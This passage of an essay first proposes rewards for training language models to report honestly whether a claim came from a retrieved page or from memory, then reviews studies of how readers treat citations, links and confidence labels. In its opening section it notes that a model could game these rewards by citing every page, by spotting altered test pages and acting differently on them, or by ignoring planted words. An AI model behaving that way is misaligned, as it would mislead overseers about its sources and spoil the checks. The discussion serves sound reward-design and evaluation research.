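The date-replacement test that Abbas and colleagues used could provide the missing check. They used it only to measure models, but a developer could turn it into a reward. The model would answer a question from the retrieved pages and either cite each claim or label it "from memory". The software would then change a fact in those pages and have the model answer again. The reward would depend on whether the first answer's label matched what happened:

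| Second answer | The model had cited the page | The model had written "from memory" |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the altered fact | +1 | −1 |
| Keeps the original fact | −1 | +1 |

Llama-3.1-8B relied on memory for 15.7% of its claims in that test. If it cited a source for every claim, its reward would average about 0.69 per claim (0.843 − 0.157), compared with 1 if it labeled every claim accurately. Unlike a support reward, this reward falls when a model cites a page that agrees with a claim it made from memory.

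A model could still earn full marks by accepting every page as true and citing it. Its reports of its sources would be honest, but the assistant would be easier to fool. To prevent this, the developer would have to include ordinary questions where some pages are wrong, and reward the model for answering correctly and noting where its answer differs from the source. A model might also learn to recognise altered pages and behave differently when it sees one, though keeping the alterations small would make that harder.

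Abbas and colleagues found that the share of remembered claims rose from 5.4% to 12.6% when they increased the number of worked examples in the prompt from zero to four. So a developer who always trained with the same prompt might get labels that were accurate only for that prompt.

Khan and Bhuyan suggest a different penalty, though they haven't trained a model with it. They would run their planting test during training and penalise the model if its citation moved to the altered passage. The test needs no judge, so it would take little compute. In their experiments, the planted words always came at the end of a passage. A model trained this way could learn to ignore the last few words, so the software would need to plant words in different positions.

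Their penalty would make citations harder to divert, but a model that remembers every answer and always cites the same suitable passage would never incur it. Altering the fact in the passage would catch that model. The two rewards could be combined, although each requires the model to answer every training question at least one more time. Replacing dates also works for only a minority of longer explanations, so a developer would need to make other kinds of changes, such as changing names or reversing a finding. Leaving one of these kinds out of training and then testing the model on it would show whether the model had learned to report its sources or only to recognise altered dates.

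## What readers do with citations

Most readers don't open the sources an assistant cites. Links still make people trust an answer slightly more, sometimes even when the links are broken. But when links lead to accurate pages, people are less likely to accept a wrong answer.

### How often people open a source

The best-known figure comes from Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025), which used the browsing records of 900 US adults in March 2025. Of their 68,879 Google searches, 12,593 produced an AI summary. People clicked a link in the summary on 1% of visits to those pages. They clicked an ordinary search result on 8% of those visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without a summary.

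Pew inferred the clicks by comparing the next address each person visited with the links on the results page. It collected those links in April by running the searches again, and it kept only the first three sources in each summary, so it could have missed some clicks. If a link appeared in both the summary and the ordinary results, Pew counted a click on it towards the summary, which would push the figure up. Even if the true rate were several times higher than the measured one, it would still be low.

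*Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) reports the same percentages, apparently from the same data, so it isn't independent confirmation. A newer Pew Research Center survey, from February 2026, found that 60% of US adults read AI search summaries at least sometimes, but it didn't measure clicking.

ChatGPT users don't follow links often either. *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (Shi, Gu and Zhu, 2026) used US desktop browsing records from October 2024 to July 2025. People visited an outside website from 5.4% of ChatGPT sessions, compared with 31.1% of Google queries. In about three-quarters of the households that used ChatGPT, nobody followed a link from it during the ten months. Some ChatGPT sessions involved no web search, so there may have been no links to open. Visits to outside websites were more common when people were also browsing sites for software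 developers (13.6%) or academic research (12.9%).

Even people asked to judge an answer often don't open its links. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 students to evaluate the accuracy of answers from nine assistants but did not mention the references. ChatGPT's references got the most attention, but the students clicked only about 12% of them and hovered over about 22%.

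### What a click shows about checking

A reader who doesn't click may still check the answer. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,000 US adults who used AI at least monthly. Only 39 said they never verified answers, and 14 said they always did. The most common method was to look for more information online, which doesn't appear in click records if the reader starts a new search. However, people may overstate how often they check.

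Readers may open a source to read further or buy a product, without comparing the page with the answer, so a click doesn't necessarily mean that they doubt the answer. *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* (2026) treats clicks as a sign that a report was useful. In that study, the click rate for links was 5.5% in reports that a language model had rated as high quality and 3.8% in those it had rated as low quality. If people clicked mainly to check doubtful claims, one might expect a higher rate in the low-quality reports.

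### Links and trust

*Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) distinguishes trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is a choice. Most experiments on citations measure trust, usually by asking people to rate an answer.

In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) showed 4,927 US adults Google's answers to nine questions on subjects such as gun control, inflation and vaccines. One group saw the answers with links, and another saw the same text without them. Links raised trust by 0.091 points on a 7-point scale and willingness to share the answer by 0.121. Both effects are tiny, though unlikely to be due to chance.

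For seven of the questions, the researchers also tested versions with one link replaced by a broken or irrelevant one. Trust fell by only 0.021 points, which could easily be chance. They conclude that even invalid links increase trust. The evidence is weaker for irrelevant links than for broken ones, because they used irrelevant links in only two questions. The margin of error for those two was about 0.13 points, more than the whole effect of having links. They left any other links in the answer unchanged, so the result may not hold for an answer whose links are all bad.

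In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions of their own. The answers came with no citations, one or five, and some participants got random citations taken from other people's questions. Relevant citations raised trust by 0.394 points on a 10-point scale. Trust was 0.268 points lower with random citations than with relevant ones, which leaves a gain of about 0.13 over having no citations. Ding and colleagues report that random citations also increase trust, but a gain that small is probably within the margin of error for a study of this size. Five citations raised trust no more than one did.

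The experiment's software added even the relevant citations after ChatGPT had finished its answer, by sending the answer to Google and attaching the top results. Participants still trusted the answers more, although ChatGPT had not used those pages to write the answers.

Participants checked the citations on about 10% of the answers that had any. Checking meant hovering over a citation to see its web address, which is much less than reading the page. Participants gave lower trust ratings to the answers they checked, but doubt may have prompted the check. Those who checked a random citation didn't trust the chatbot's later answers any less.

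### Links and wrong answers

Trust ratings don't show whether a link helps anyone avoid a mistake. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 308 people. Each person answered eight hard questions, such as whether Brazil has more than two-thirds of South America's population, with help from an invented assistant called Theta. Theta was wrong half the time, and its answers came with an explanation, three links, both or neither. The table shows how often people gave the same answer as Theta.

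| Theta's answer came with | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| An explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Explanations made people agree with Theta more often whether it was right or wrong. Links increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones, as a citation should. People still accepted most of the wrong answers, partly because the researchers chose questions that most people get wrong.

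Whether an assistant should give an explanation along with its links depends on how often it is right. If *a* is the share of questions it gets right, readers with links alone would answer 0.734*a* + 0.318(1 − *a*) of the questions correctly, and readers with both would answer 0.799*a* + 0.231(1 − *a*) correctly. Readers would do better with both once *a* passes about 57%. This assumes that people would rely on a more accurate assistant as much as on a less accurate one, which they might not.

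Some of Theta's explanations contradicted its answers. It answered "yes" to the question about Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People agreed with 69.7% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations and 83.3% of the wrong answers with consistent explanations. Only three questions had contradictory explanations, so differences between the questions may account for part of the gap.

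More than half the participants (189 of 308) never opened a link. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link gave the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but didn't open any. Opening a source therefore didn't guarantee that people would find the mistake, even though the pages were real and mostly accurate. People also spent longer on a question when they opened a link, an average of 2.1 minutes compared with 1.1 when they didn't.

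### When nobody opens the link

These results point to a problem with citing by default. If a link makes an answer look better researched, it can increase trust in a wrong answer among readers who never open it. Let s be the share of readers who open the source, d the increase in belief in the wrong answer among those who don't, and e the decrease among those who do. The link reduces false belief overall only if

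s · e > (1 − s) · d, or s > d/(d + e)

Suppose d is 2 percentage points and e is 30. The link then helps if more than about 6% of readers open it. That threshold is well above the 1% in Pew's data and well below the 26% of cases in which participants in Kim and colleagues' study opened a link. If the cited page repeats the error, e is zero or negative, and opening the link doesn't help.

It isn't clear how large d is, or whether it is above zero. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, people who had links but didn't open them accepted 76% of the wrong answers, while people without links accepted about 80%. People chose whether to open the links, so the comparison is rough, but it gives no sign that unopened links led to more mistakes. Links did make people more confident, though. When Theta was wrong and gave no explanation, average confidence was 5.43 out of 7 with links and 4.92 without.

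Defenders of citations reply that not everyone has to check. If 1% of readers open a source and a fifth of them notice the error, each reader has a 0.2% chance of catching it. With 1,000 readers, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 86%. This is a good argument for citing sources in a summary that Google shows to many people, as long as someone reports the error and Google corrects it. The argument is much weaker for a private conversation, where the answer may have only one reader. Journalists and researchers can still audit samples of such answers, as the broadcasters did, and links make the audits easier.

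People could also protect one another by checking an answer before they pass it on. About half of the respondents to Warren and colleagues' survey gave this as a reason for verifying. But Li and Aral found that links made people more willing to share an answer, and that replacing one link with a bad one didn't measurably change that willingness.

Another reply is that some readers have to check sources. A lawyer is responsible for the references in a court filing, whoever or whatever found them, and an editor is responsible for a published quotation. A link saves them the time of finding the source, so V in the toy rule is high for them even if most other readers ignore the link. Shi and colleagues' higher rates around academic and developer sites fit this view, but don't show whether people were checking anything. Busy professionals may also fail to check sources even when they are obliged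 to.

Designers can also make checking easier by showing the relevant passage beside the claim. The eight people Warren and colleagues interviewed tended to prefer excerpts to bare links, because excerpts took less effort to check. The students in Ouyang and Narechania's study hovered over references more often than they clicked them, which also suggests that people will look at a source if they don't have to leave the answer. But a reader who sees only the excerpt may not notice when it is taken out of context, as GopherCite's quotation about Red Bull was.

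### Confidence wording and warnings

An assistant can also tell readers how sure it is. In an experiment, Warren and colleagues showed 5,151 US adults a screenshot of a chatbot giving a right or wrong answer to a question about a houseplant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Some versions had a confidence label, a percentage, source icons, or icons with wording such as "Plant experts agree".

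People rated the accuracy of answers marked as high confidence 3.77 out of 5, and answers marked as low confidence 3.62. The gap between ratings of right and wrong answers was almost the same, so the confidence label influenced people about as much as whether the answer was true. Once the researchers revealed whether each answer was correct, the type of indicator no longer made a significant difference to trust.

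The researchers attached high- and low-confidence signals to right and wrong answers alike, so the experiment tested whether people react to such signals, not whether accurate ones help. Participants saw the answers in screenshots, so they could not open the sources. In the interviews, one person took high confidence to mean that the system had already double-checked the answer and that there was no need to check it again.

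Even well-calibrated confidence may not improve decisions. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) cites an earlier finding that confidence scores made people's trust more appropriate but their decisions no more accurate, because people couldn't tell right answers from wrong ones with similar scores. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), an uncertainty score for the whole answer lowered people's confidence in their own final answers from 4.25 to 4.09 out of 5. The effect didn't differ significantly between questions the model answered correctly and those it got wrong.

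Li and Aral's experiment comes closest to testing a "from memory" label. They highlighted some statements in green, meaning Google had found similar content, and others in orange, meaning it had found conflicting content or nothing relevant. Highlighting lowered trust by 0.157 points, and showing only the orange lowered it by a further 0.338 points. People also spent about five seconds less on each answer, with no sign that the warnings made them examine it more closely. Links made them spend about six seconds more.

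### Which forms of disclosure researchers have tested

| Form of disclosure | Evidence from readers in these studies |
|---|---|
| Links | Experiments on trust and on accepting wrong answers |
| Confidence labels, percentages and wording | Experiments on trust and perceived accuracy |
| Highlighting based on what a search found | An experiment on trust, sharing and time spent |
| Quoted passages | Reactions in eight interviews |
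| A "Researched" button that lists sources | Reactions in the same interviews |
| "From memory" labels, search logs and stated cutoffs | None; proposals only |

The orange highlighting is an imperfect guide to the effect of a "from memory" label. A reader who learns that a search found no support has a reason to doubt the claim, while "from memory" means only that the assistant didn't search. If the label lowered trust in every remembered claim equally, readers would doubt many correct statements about settled facts. A useful experiment would put the label on both right and wrong answers, let people search for themselves, and measure whether they corrected more of the wrong answers without giving up the right ones.
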